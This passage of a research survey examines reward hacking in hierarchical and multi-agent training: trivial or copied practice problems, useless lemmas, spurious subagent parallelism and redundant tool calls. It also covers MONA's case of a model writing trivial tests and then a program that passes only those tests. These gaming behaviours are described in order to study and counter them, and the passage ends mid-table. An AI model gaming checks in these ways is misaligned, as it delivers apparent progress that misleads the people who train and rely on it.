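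But after this relabelling, every recorded subgoal is one that the worker reached within H actions, so the manager learns nothing about more distant ones. If its network overestimates their value, the manager may keep requesting subgoals that the worker cannot reach. This is not reward hacking either, because the manager is acting on a wrong estimate and never receives the reward.

HAC therefore tests some of the subgoals. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without its usual random exploration. If it misses the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty of −H, for example −5 when the worker has five actions to reach the subgoal. Both skipping the tests and penalising every miss, including those caused by random exploration, gave clearly worse results. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), which also describes the method, states that the signals can conflict: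 the manager may learn from one episode that a subgoal is useful and be penalised for it in another. According to the paper, these conflicts should fade as the worker improves.

It is unclear which relabelling method is better. Two-level HAC clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks in Levy and colleagues' tests. But *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the relabelling methods on a U-shaped ant maze and found that HIRO's worked better.

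### Subgoals that are too easy or too literal

A manager could also set subgoals that are too easy. HIRO's worker earns its maximum reward of 0 if its subgoal is to stay where it is. The manager gains nothing by setting such a subgoal, because it earns only the task reward. In HAC, the manager receives −1 for each subgoal that does not complete the task and 0 for the one that does. If the goal is ten steps away, the manager receives a total of −1 for two subgoals of five steps, but −4 for five subgoals of two steps. This discourages small subgoals, while a separate penalty for missed subgoals discourages ones that are too large.

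The worker can still satisfy a subgoal in a way that ruins the task. In another of HIRO's tests, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant walks forward, it pushes the block into a position that closes the path. A worker told to move forward could hack its reward by doing this, because the reward depends on the position of the ant's body and not on where the block ends up. The manager, however, gets less task reward when the path is blocked, so it can learn to send the ant around the block first and have it push from the side. HIRO succeeded in 92% of attempts.

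That protection depends on the manager's reward. If the designer instead rewarded the manager for every subgoal the worker reached, the manager's best subgoal would be the ant's current position, and both levels would earn the maximum reward while the ant stood still.

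## How can subgoals, lemmas and practice problems written by a model be exploited?

An ant clearly gains nothing from a subgoal it already satisfies. Subgoals written by a language model are harder to judge because they are prose, program code or mathematical statements. The model may write subtasks for a robot, lemmas for a proof or practice problems for another model. Sometimes it also writes the test for whether a part is done.

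### Subtasks and reward code for robots

Reward functions for simulated robots are usually short programs that read positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator. Eureka, a 2023 method, used a language model to write them. The model wrote several reward programs from a task description, reinforcement learning trained a policy on each, and the model revised the best program using statistics about its reward terms.

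Very different behaviours can produce similar statistics, as Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, point out. In their tests, Eureka's reward led a simulated humanoid to throw a package to its target instead of pushing it there. Their own system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), adds subtasks and video:

1. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, divides the instruction into subtasks. For the package, it wrote seven, including placing both hands on the box and pushing it forward.
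2. The model writes several reward programs, each a weighted sum with terms for the subtasks.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each program.
4. The model examines videos of the policies, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score.
5. The system keeps the program with the highest average score. The model then rewrites unclear subtasks and the reward code, and the next round begins.

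The reward code represented "push the box forward" as a term based on the box's speed towards the target, regardless of what moved the box. In one round, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso against it, with only weak hand contact. Because the program added its terms together, the policy lost some of the contact reward but kept the reward for moving the box.

The revised program multiplied the reward for forward motion by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's value is 0.9 and the right hand's is 0, the average is 0.45 but the smaller value is 0, so moving the box earns no reward.

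On this task, RDA's policies soon delivered the package every time, but their alignment score was only 0.30. For this score, another vision-language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the videos match the instruction. Further revisions to the reward raised it to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Over four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. Throwing the package is therefore reward hacking only if the true objective includes how the package travels. The alignment scores should be treated with some caution, because the model that revised the rewards and the one that rated the videos both came from OpenAI and may overlook the same faults.

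The video analysis did the most to correct the behaviour. On two test tasks, adding it raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Adding subtasks then raised alignment only to 0.84, but increased the success rate from 83% to 100%. Subtasks can also interfere with one another. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it, much as the grasping reward kept Popov and colleagues' robot arm from letting go of its brick.

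RDA's model could in principle raise its scores by rewriting a hard subtask as an easy one, since it both writes and grades the subtasks. Lee and colleagues report no such case. The model's parameters do not change during the process, so it cannot learn to do this from the scores. RDA also keeps the number of subtasks fixed, which prevents the model from splitting them.

### Lemmas that are true but useless

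Mathematicians often prove a theorem by first proving smaller statements, called lemmas. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If Lean accepts the proof of a lemma, the lemma is true, but it may still be useless for proving the theorem.

Suppose a model has to prove a theorem G and earns a reward for every lemma it proves. It could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3 and so on, and the proof checker Lean would accept every proof. It could also propose a lemma that restates G. G then follows from the lemma in one line, so the split is logically valid, but the lemma is as hard to prove as G.

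*Prover Agent* (2025) derives when lemmas help and concludes that the best ones divide a problem into parts of roughly equal difficulty. Suppose a model proves a theorem G once in 10,000 attempts on average. If two lemmas divide the work so that each takes about 100 attempts, the model needs about 200 attempts to prove G. If the only lemma restates G, the model still needs about 10,000.

A simple protection is to reward only the finished proof. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used this as their main reward in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. To collect training examples, they had a large general model, DeepSeek-V3, plan each proof in ordinary language and write the plan in Lean as a list of lemmas, with placeholders for the missing proofs. A smaller model then tried to prove the lemmas, using earlier ones as premises. Once it proved them all, the lemmas' proofs together gave a complete proof of the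 theorem. Ren and colleagues first trained their prover on hundreds of these proofs and plans, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for any other.

This reward gives no credit for useless lemmas. The prover's final proofs often departed from the lemmas it had planned, but this was not reward hacking, because a proof can be valid without following the plan. Ren and colleagues wanted the plan to guide the proof, so early in training they penalised proofs that left out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, but give no separate figure for the improvement. A proof could avoid the penalty by including lemmas it does not need, or by following a plan whose only lemma restates the theorem. The model would gain little from such a plan, though, because it would still have to finish the proof.

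### Rewarding the split itself

Rewarding only finished proofs teaches little if the model rarely finishes one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, therefore reward a split before the model has proved its lemmas. Their system proves that computer programs meet their specifications. For a theorem G and lemmas L₁ to L_k, the reward is

S = v × max(1 − D/d(G), 0)

D = T × log[exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(L_k)/T)]

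Here d counts the operators in a statement, such as "and", "for all" or a function that filters a list, and T is a constant. When T is small, D is slightly more than the operator count of the longest lemma. The factor v is 1 if Lean accepts a proof of G that uses every lemma and random tests find no counterexample to any lemma, and 0 otherwise. The random tests are necessary because a false lemma can make a theorem easy to prove. For example, every theorem follows from the claim that some list is both empty and longer than zero, but nobody can prove that claim.

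In one of the paper's examples, the theorem has 18 operators and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, D is 8.31 and the reward is 1 − 8.31/18 = 0.54. A single lemma that restates the theorem has D = 18 and gets a reward of 0. Adding lemmas also lowers the reward, because each one increases D. A third lemma with 8 operators would reduce the reward to 0.51.

Across three benchmarks, Lean rejected 45–59% of attempted splits because the lemmas did not yield the theorem, and random tests found a false lemma in 32–46% of runs. These rates mostly measure the difficulty of splitting, not reward hacking. The operator count was a good predictor of which theorems the system could prove. On one benchmark, a theorem it proved had a better score than one it did not prove about 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the share of theorems proved on that benchmark from 66.1% to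 68.8%, in a single training run.

However, a short statement can be very hard to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated with only a few operators. A model could therefore earn a high reward with short lemmas that it cannot prove. Li and colleagues list counting operators as a limitation but report no exploit of this kind.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses a language model to judge difficulty instead. A plan earns 1 if it has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and gets a score of at least 0.7 from the judge, which considers whether the lemmas make the problem easier. Any other plan earns −1. The minimum of three could lead a model to add a trivial lemma to a plan with two good ones, but the reward doesn't increase with further lemmas.

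### Checking the stages of a plan

Researchers also use Lean to state conditions outside mathematics. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to repair software and use the command line. The agent explores the task, writes a plan with several stages and carries it out. A language model translates the plan into Lean, with conditions for the start and end of each stage, and matches the agent's actions to the stages. Programs check the conditions where they can, and a language model judges the rest.

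The outcome reward α is 1 if the agent solves the task and −1 if it fails. The stage reward β is 1 if a stage meets its final condition and −1 if it does not. Each action in the stage then earns

r = α + wβ

where w is 0.5 for a solved task and 0.2 for a failed one. If a program flags a tool call as pointless, for example because it repeats the previous command, its reward drops to −1 unless it is already lower.

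| | Stage condition met | Stage condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task solved, flagged call | −1 | −1 |
| Task failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Task failed, flagged call | −1 | −1.2 |

The stage rewards apply only when no attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do. In other groups, every action receives α. The weights are small enough that, except for flagged calls, an action in a failed attempt never receives more than an action in a successful one. But as with step inflation, a weakness in the scoring matters a great deal when every attempt in a group fails.

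Wang and colleagues observed such an exploit when they trained a model for 30 steps without the penalty for pointless calls. The model learned to satisfy the judge with commands that only printed text or reread the same files. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model. Training without the penalty still raised the share of tasks solved on a benchmark of real software repairs from 44.0% to 49.4%, but training with the penalty raised it to 56.0%.

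The penalty does not remove the incentive completely. In a failed attempt, a flagged call earns −1 if it helps get the stage judged complete and −1.2 if the stage fails. Training with the penalty still produced almost no repeated commands, probably because unflagged calls in a completed stage earn more, at −0.8.

An agent that writes its own plan could also choose stages that are easy to complete. Wang and colleagues reduce this incentive by giving the plan's text only the outcome reward. With the full method and longer training, their larger model solved 77.3% of tasks on TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line work, up from 69.6% for the starting model.

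### Practice problems that teach nothing

If a model cannot solve any of its target problems, it may learn from easier ones. In many systems, one model (the setter) writes practice problems and another (the solver) attempts them. Designers usually base the setter's reward on how often the solver succeeds.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a solver on 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each unsolved theorem, the setter writes a related but simpler one, and the solver tries to prove it eight times. The setter's difficulty reward is the share of attempts that fail, but it drops to zero if all eight fail or if the problem is among the easiest 30%. The reward is therefore highest, at 0.875, when exactly one attempt succeeds.

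This reward does not depend on whether a problem teaches the solver anything. In a run with only the difficulty reward, the setter began writing long, convoluted statements. Over 80% of them ended in several claims joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. Lean could still check the proofs, and the solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, but these problems were less useful for the target theorems.

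As a remedy, Bailey and colleagues multiply the difficulty reward by a score from a third model, the Guide, which rates how relevant a problem is to its target theorem and how clearly the setter has formulated it. With the Guide, the setter's problems stayed similar in form to the targets. A curve fitted to the results predicts that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This gap is small given that the fitted limit varied by about 1.1% when the researchers left out parts of the data. The Guide also depended on human oversight, because the researchers had studied the setter's flawed problems in a test run and then instructed the Guide to penalize such flaws.

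*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable setter could always find a strategy that earns high rewards and teaches the solver nothing useful. This is a theoretical prediction, not an observed result. The argument starts from the fact that such a setter has an ideal success rate to aim for. With Bailey and colleagues' difficulty reward, for example, a problem that the solver solves with probability p earns on average

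(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

if we ignore the rule about the easiest 30%. This is highest when p is about 0.26. In a task with short answers, a question that the solver can only answer by guessing among four options would come very close to this ideal.

### Copied and ill-posed problems

Rewarding relevance can also encourage copying. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the setter a higher reward if training on its problem would change the solver's parameters in a similar direction to training on a reference proof. In the Lean experiments, the reference was the solver's own proof of a theorem that the setter could see. The setter learned to copy that theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies, and a separate check found that many differed from the original only in the names of variables and theorems.

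To prevent copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the problem and the theorem. An exact copy has J = 1 and gets no reward. With this correction, copies made up less than 0.5% of the problems from round 60 onwards. On average over rounds 15–115, the solver had proved 13.6 more of the 3,323 target theorems than with a difficulty reward. Without the correction, it had still proved 3.1 more, so copying reduced the gain by about ten theorems. Each figure comes from a single run.

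A setter can also earn reward from ill-posed problems, which have no single correct answer. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the setter writes a short Python program and the solver predicts its output. The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, even if the solver never succeeds, so a program whose output changes unpredictably from run to run can earn nearly the full reward. In some versions of the experiment, the setter also supplies the answers used to calculate its reward. It can then earn reward by supplying a wrong answer, because the solver's correct predictions count as mistakes.

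Pu and colleagues compared training on Python programs with and without a filter that admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every program has exactly one output. The solver earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other answers to the same problem. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training, which started at about 14% for Python and 53% for the small language.

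| Solver's reward | Python, with filter | Python, without | Small language, with filter | Small language, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | 67% | 0.2–0.7% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, programs with unpredictable outputs filled the Python training data, and accuracy collapsed even when the solver's reward used the true output. The same reward caused no collapse in the small language, where such programs cannot exist. Rewarding agreement failed in both languages, because a solver that always gives the same answer earns the full reward even if that answer is wrong.

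The damage can be hard to notice at first. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that failed the check, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems collapsed only when they let through 40%.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more for stable training than the choice of reward does. But filtering for well-posed problems does not ensure that they are useful. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the setter still produced convoluted theorems that helped little, even though Lean checked every proof.

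*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) therefore combines both kinds of check. Its setter writes optimisation problems and code to solve them. The reward multiplies three factors: whether the problem is valid, whether the code finds the same optimum as standard software, and whether the problem's structure makes it useful for training. The system estimates usefulness from problems of medium difficulty for the current solver, so the standard changes as the solver improves. A simpler all-or-nothing reward gave worse results.

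## How do systems that delegate to subagents game measures of delegation?

A language model that writes subtasks can hand them to other model instances to work on in parallel, so reading a dozen web pages takes about as long as reading the slowest one. But a model has to learn to delegate, and designers can most easily reward what a program can count, such as how many subagents the model starts or how many finish. The clearest public account of the problems this causes is about Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI.

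### An orchestrator that learns and subagents that do not

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can use tools itself or start a group of subagents, each with its own subtask. The orchestrator reads the subagents' results, then decides what to do next. According to Kimi's announcement, a single task can involve up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers like any other response from its environment. Moonshot chose this design partly to avoid the credit assignment problem, since the correctness of the final answer does not show which subagents worked well.

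Freezing the subagents also removes one of the two exploits in the earlier example of the contractor and the painter, because a frozen subagent cannot learn to report unfinished jobs as complete. The orchestrator can still learn to assign whichever jobs earn the most reward.

### Rewards for starting and for finishing

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

R = r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

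Here r_perf scores the result of the whole task, r_parallel rewards starting subagents, r_finish is the share of subtasks that the subagents complete, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

Moonshot added r_parallel to prevent what it calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything alone. Suppose an untrained orchestrator solves 40% of tasks alone but only 30% when it delegates, because it words its subtasks badly. Training on results then makes it delegate less, so it has fewer chances to learn to word subtasks well. Like the collapse of options into single actions, this is a failure to learn, not reward hacking.

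Rewarding an orchestrator for starting subagents creates its own exploit, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism: the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. r_finish is meant to discourage this, because subagents without a workable subtask lower the share that finish.

Moonshot's report does not give the weights, so the next table uses an invented value of 0.2 for both. In the table, r_parallel is the share of 20 available subagents that the orchestrator starts, and the final answer is always correct. An orchestrator that works alone gets no finish reward.

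| Behaviour | Reward for starting only | Rewards for starting and finishing | Both weights zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 useful subtasks, all finished | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| The same 4, plus 16 subagents that finish nothing | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| The same 4, plus 16 trivial subtasks, all finished | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

With these numbers, the finish reward exactly cancels the advantage of starting 16 useless subagents. But it increases the reward for trivial subtasks, such as "report today's date". Trivial subtasks can also hide failures. If subagents finish three of four real subtasks, the finish rate is 75%, and adding 16 trivial ones raises it to 95%, just as extra correct steps diluted a wrong one in step inflation. This is an inference from the formula, and Moonshot does not describe such a case.

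The exploit is also easier if r_parallel counts subagents than if it measures speedup, because idle subagents raise the count without making the work faster. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes r_parallel as a reward for genuine speedup over working alone. Moonshot itself calls it an "instantiation reward" and says it encourages the orchestrator to start subagents.

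Moonshot's main safeguard is to reduce both weights to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result of the task. Zhang argues that this is necessary because an orchestrator will later exploit any reward that gets it to delegate early in training. The timing is difficult because the orchestrator may go back to working alone if the weights fall too soon, and has more time to learn to pad if they fall too late. Zhang found no theory of how to choose the schedule, and Moonshot has not published the schedule it used.

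Setting the weights to zero removes the reward for padding but doesn't penalise it. In the last column of the table, 16 trivial subtasks don't lower the orchestrator's reward, so training won't discourage padding unless the extra subagents interfere with the task.

### Counting the longest chain of work

Moonshot also changed how it counts work. It divides a run into stages, in each of which the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents. The number of critical steps is

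C = Σₜ [m(t) + maxᵢ s(i, t)]

where m(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and s(i, t) is the number taken by subagent i. Only the subagent with the most steps counts, because the others work at the same time.

Suppose a task needs 12 steps. If the orchestrator uses one step to divide it evenly among four subagents, each takes three steps, for a total of 1 + 3 = 4 critical steps. If the orchestrator starts 100 subagents but one does all the work, the total is 1 + 12 = 13, one more than if the orchestrator had worked alone.

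| Division of the work | Total steps | Critical steps | Total divided by critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 4 subagents with 3 steps each | 13 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 4 subagents with 9, 1, 1 and 1 steps | 13 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 1 subagent with 12 steps, 99 idle | 13 | 13 | 1.0 |
| 4 subagents that each do all 12 steps | 49 | 13 | 3.8 |
| 4 subagents with 3 steps each, 96 with 1 trivial step | 109 | 4 | 27.3 |

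Moonshot limits the number of critical steps in a run. With a limit of 10, the orchestrator could not finish this task alone or with 99 idle subagents, but it could with four subagents that share the work. The orchestrator therefore has to divide the work usefully to earn the task reward itself. This incentive remains after λ₁ and λ₂ reach zero, which may be why the orchestrator did not return to working alone. Moonshot also trained on tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searches across many independent sources, but did not tell the model to work in parallel.

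However, the limit does not discourage waste. In the last row of the table, the system does more than eight times as much work as in the second row but still takes four critical steps.

The ratio in the last column is even easier to inflate. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) uses it as a measure of speedup but warns that redundant subagents can raise it. The ratio compares a run with the same run carried out one step at a time, so unnecessary work counts as time saved. In the table, four subagents that all do the same work get a higher ratio than four that divide it among themselves, even though the redundant four take longer than the orchestrator would alone.

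During Kimi K2.5's training, accuracy and parallel work increased together. On broad searches, the finished system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score for the items it found rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. Spurious parallelism alone would not produce these gains. But according to Zhang, Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training, including comparisons with parts of the method removed. It is therefore unclear how serious spurious parallelism was or which safeguard did most to prevent it.

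### Other exploits in teams of models

Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, lists five kinds of reward hacking in systems with several language models.

| Exploit | What earns the reward | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | Starting subagents that do no useful work | Rewarding finished subtasks, counting critical steps |
| Free-riding | Sharing a team's reward while contributing little | Estimating each agent's contribution |
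| Padded messages | Writing longer messages for a judge that scores them | Rewarding a resolved debate, not its length |
| Redundant tool calls | Making calls that succeed but do not help | Rewarding calls only if the task succeeds |
| Collusion with the judge | Pleasing a judge from the same model family | Training the judge against a formal proof checker |

Zhang writes that published work reports all five and that at least two have been measured directly, but does not say which two. Zhang cites observations of padded messages in systems where models debate each other. The evidence cited for pseudo-parallelism is Moonshot's account, in which Moonshot names the behaviour but gives no figures. The chemistry model that made 18 tool calls per question is a measured case of redundant calls, though in a single agent.

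Training could teach all five exploits. Zhang uses "collusion" to mean that the policy and a closely related judge drift together, without any plan, until the judge's scores stop being informative.

Subagents learn to free-ride through the rewards they are trained on, so Kimi K2.5's frozen subagents cannot learn it. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages how much an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. If agent A solves 60% of tasks alone, agent B solves none, and the two together solve 60%, then A adds 60 points in either order and B adds nothing. B therefore gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would give it as much as A. Zhang points out that the usual calculation assumes a fixed set of agents, whereas an orchestrator decides how many to start.

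The survey separately lists ways that learning to orchestrate can fail. An orchestrator may copy a subagent's summary word for word into its own record, which makes its progress look greater without adding information. This can be an exploit if the designers reward apparent progress. An orchestrator may also send nearly every subtask to one subagent that is slightly better than the rest. This is closer to the collapse of a hierarchy, since it can happen without a flaw in the reward.

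### What would have happened without the subagent?

Designers could avoid counting subagents if they knew how much each one helped. Zhang argues that ordinary training runs do not reveal this. The value of starting a subagent at a given point is

E[R | history, start] − E[R | history, do not start]

where E stands for the average and R is the return. Both averages must refer to the same history, meaning everything that has happened in the run so far. But once the orchestrator starts a subagent, the run shows only what happens next with that subagent.

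Comparing runs that used delegation with runs that didn't can be misleading. Suppose an orchestrator delegates all hard questions and gets 40% of them right, and handles all easy questions alone and gets 80% right. Delegation appears to lower the success rate by 40 points. But if the orchestrator would have solved only 20% of the hard questions alone, delegation raised its success rate on those questions by 20 points. That 20% can't be estimated from these runs, because the orchestrator never attempted a hard question alone.

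Zhang presents this as an informal argument, not a theorem. It doesn't apply if the orchestrator sometimes delegates and sometimes doesn't after the same history, because the value can then be estimated by comparing the results. GRPO runs each question several times from the same starting point, so the first decision can meet this condition until the orchestrator always delegates or never does. Later decisions are harder to compare because two runs rarely reach exactly the same history. A program could save a run just before such a decision and continue it several times with a subagent and several times without, but this multiplies the computation needed for training.

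None of the surveyed methods for deciding when to start subagents makes such an estimate. They instead use search procedures, estimates of the task's complexity, or rewards like Moonshot's.

### Training on the result alone

Another option is to give no reward for delegation. Wu and colleagues trained research agents whose only reward was for a correct final answer. They compared several ways of using this reward on BrowseComp, a test whose answers are hard to find on the web. All the reinforcement learning runs started from the same model, which had already learned from examples how to delegate.

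| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Total steps divided by critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.50% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Reinforcement learning for the orchestrator only | 70.39% | 422 | 1.42 |
| Reinforcement learning for all, with shared credit | 71.00% | 323 | 1.39 |
| Reinforcement learning for all, with judged credit | 73.49% | 244 | 1.71 |

The orchestrator gets no reward for starting or finishing subtasks, so it cannot increase its reward by creating useless ones. But two of the three runs produced a less accurate model than the one they started from. Training only the orchestrator, as Moonshot did, also made the critical path longer. These failures to delegate well show why designers are tempted to reward delegation directly.

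The best run used a judge to decide how much of the team's credit each subagent should receive. The judge labels a subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Subagents with neutral reports get the same advantage as the orchestrator. Those with helpful reports share in the team's successes but not its failures, and those with harmful reports share only in the failures. If success gives an advantage of +1 and failure −1, the rule works as follows, before the program adjusts for the number of subagents:

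| Judge's label | Team succeeds | Team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

A subagent would benefit from pleasing the judge, even though Wu and colleagues describe the judge's labels as a filter for credit, not an additional reward. If the team succeeds half the time, reports always labelled helpful get an average advantage of +0.5, while neutral ones get 0. The judge therefore has to be hard to fool. It receives the correct answer and the evidence the subagent's tools returned, and it labels an unsupported guess neutral even if the guess is right. Helpful and harmful labels with a confidence below 0.8 also become neutral. Wu and colleagues describe no case of subagents exploiting the judge.

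### Paying for a plan only when the answer is right

Designers can also keep the intermediate rewards but make them depend on the result. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that runs several tools in parallel. The agent delegates to tools instead of subagents, but it faces the same problem of dividing work. In each phase, it writes a plan that lists the tools it will use and their dependency order. A program checks the plan against a large graph of known dependencies between tools.

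The check covers only the tools the agent lists. Suppose a task requires finding a flight, finding a hotel and booking both. A plan that lists only the flight search has no dependencies to get wrong, so it can earn the full phase reward even though it cannot complete the task. Yue and colleagues therefore multiply the phase reward by the final answer's score, which they limit to between 0 and 1.

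On ToolBench, a set of 765 tasks, the agent succeeded 49.66% of the time with this rule. When it received the phase reward regardless of its answer, success fell to 40.56%, lower than the 44.56% it achieved with no phase reward. On a second benchmark of only 50 tasks, it succeeded 24% of the time with the rule, 20% when it received the phase reward regardless of its answer, and 18% with no phase reward. The last two results differ by one task.

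Yue and colleagues attribute the drop on ToolBench to plans that are consistent but omit necessary tools. If they are right, the agent learned this exploit in training. Its slightly shorter runs fit that explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers do not report how often such plans occurred.

### A capped bonus for speed

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, went a step further and rewarded parallel work itself, but only in small amounts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to divide its reasoning about mathematics problems into threads that run at the same time. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of

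min(0.5 × (1 − L/N), 0.2)

where L is the number of tokens in the longest chain and N is the total number of tokens. A wrong answer earns nothing.

The bonus has the same weakness as the ratio of total to critical steps. If the model splits a 10,000-token solution into two equal threads, L/N is 0.5 and the bonus reaches its maximum of 0.2. If it writes the whole solution twice, in two parallel threads, L is 10,000 and N is 20,000, so the bonus is again 0.2 even though the model has saved no time.

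Lian and colleagues looked for this kind of hacking and found no clear evidence of it. They credit the cap on the bonus, the well-divided examples the model first learned from, and a limit of 40,000 tokens per solution. Their results on AIME 2024 support this. The longest chain averaged 16,900 of 21,100 tokens, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.10, half the maximum.

One of Lian and colleagues' comparison runs looks more suspicious. It kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they removed from their main method. As in step inflation, this division can turn a tiny difference in reward into a full-sized advantage. In this run, that can happen when every answer in a group is correct and only the speed bonus varies.

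| Training | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest chain | Approximate bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 0.10 |
| With the division | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 0.19 |

The last column is an estimate from the average lengths. In the run with the division, the bonus for a correct answer was almost at its maximum, yet the model was slower and less accurate. One would expect this pattern from a model that pads its parallel work. Lian and colleagues blame the normalisation for putting speed ahead of correctness, but they do not report whether the additional threads were redundant.

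The main model did produce duplicated threads in one example. When asked how many zeros 42! ends in, it planned one thread to calculate the answer and another to test the method on smaller numbers, but both threads did both jobs. The answer was correct, but splitting the work achieved little. Lian and colleagues present this as a failure to follow the plan, and a single example cannot show whether the bonus encouraged it.

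They therefore recommend comparing a parallel model with one trained to reason in sequence, rather than with its own total. On AIME 2025, the parallel model's total was 1.18 times its longest chain, but it was only 1.03 times as fast as the sequential model. In a test on 50 problems, spreading the threads over four processors cut the average time from 162 to 142 seconds.

### Busy subagents that save little time

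Models can also delegate badly without having learned to exploit anything. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten existing models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, including searching the web, downloading files and diagnosing software failures. It measured how many subagents were running on average and how much time parallel work saved.

Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues conclude that the time saved depends on avoiding repeated work and unnecessary waiting, not on the number of subagents. But their measure divides the combined duration of all model and tool calls by the actual running time, so it wrongly counts repeated work done in parallel as time saved.

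The SwarmBench results are evidence of poor delegation, but not of a trained exploit. Kimi K2.5 was rewarded in training for starting subagents, which might explain why it ran so many. SwarmBench cannot show this, because it tests finished models and does not vary their training. Qwen3.5-397B also ran far more subagents than most of the other models.

Wu and colleagues give another example of the amount of parallel work being a poor measure of whether delegation helps. Before their training, giving the model subagents lowered its accuracy on BrowseComp from 59.0% to 58.0%. After training, subagents raised it from 66.5% to 73.5%. Yet the ratio of total to critical steps, which measures parallel work, rose only from 1.69 to 1.71.

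Subagents may also appear useful only because they allow a system to do more work. To test this, Gao and colleagues gave a single agent as much money to spend as a team led by the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger budget raised the single agent's score on writing long texts from 26.19 to 31.25, but the team scored 40.50. The team also did better at understanding large sets of documents and at broad web searches, but not at diagnosing software failures.

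## Can every part pass inspection while the whole fails?

Anyone who inspects the right part of the work can see a trivial subtask or a duplicated thread, but some failures don't show up in any single part. Ten tests of a program can all be correct and still miss nearly every bug, and an argument can be wrong even though each of its claims is almost certainly true.

### Steps that pay off only together

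*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, where each step is necessary but not sufficient. In one example, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward for passing its own tests. For one task, removing consecutive duplicates from a list, the model wrote tests that checked only that an empty list stays empty, then wrote a program that always returns an empty list. The tests are correct and the program passes them, but the program doesn't do the task.

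Ordinary training encourages this because the reward for the program also reinforces the earlier choice of tests. Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), breaks that link. It trains each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule. When the agent acts at step i, the two methods maximise the expected value of different sums:

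| Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|
| rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … | rᵢ + fᵢ |

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward and fᵢ is the overseer's forecast. In the programming experiment, another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. This score had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the program would pass 60% of a varied set of tests and 100% of a trivial set, and both sets get full marks for correctness.

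| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
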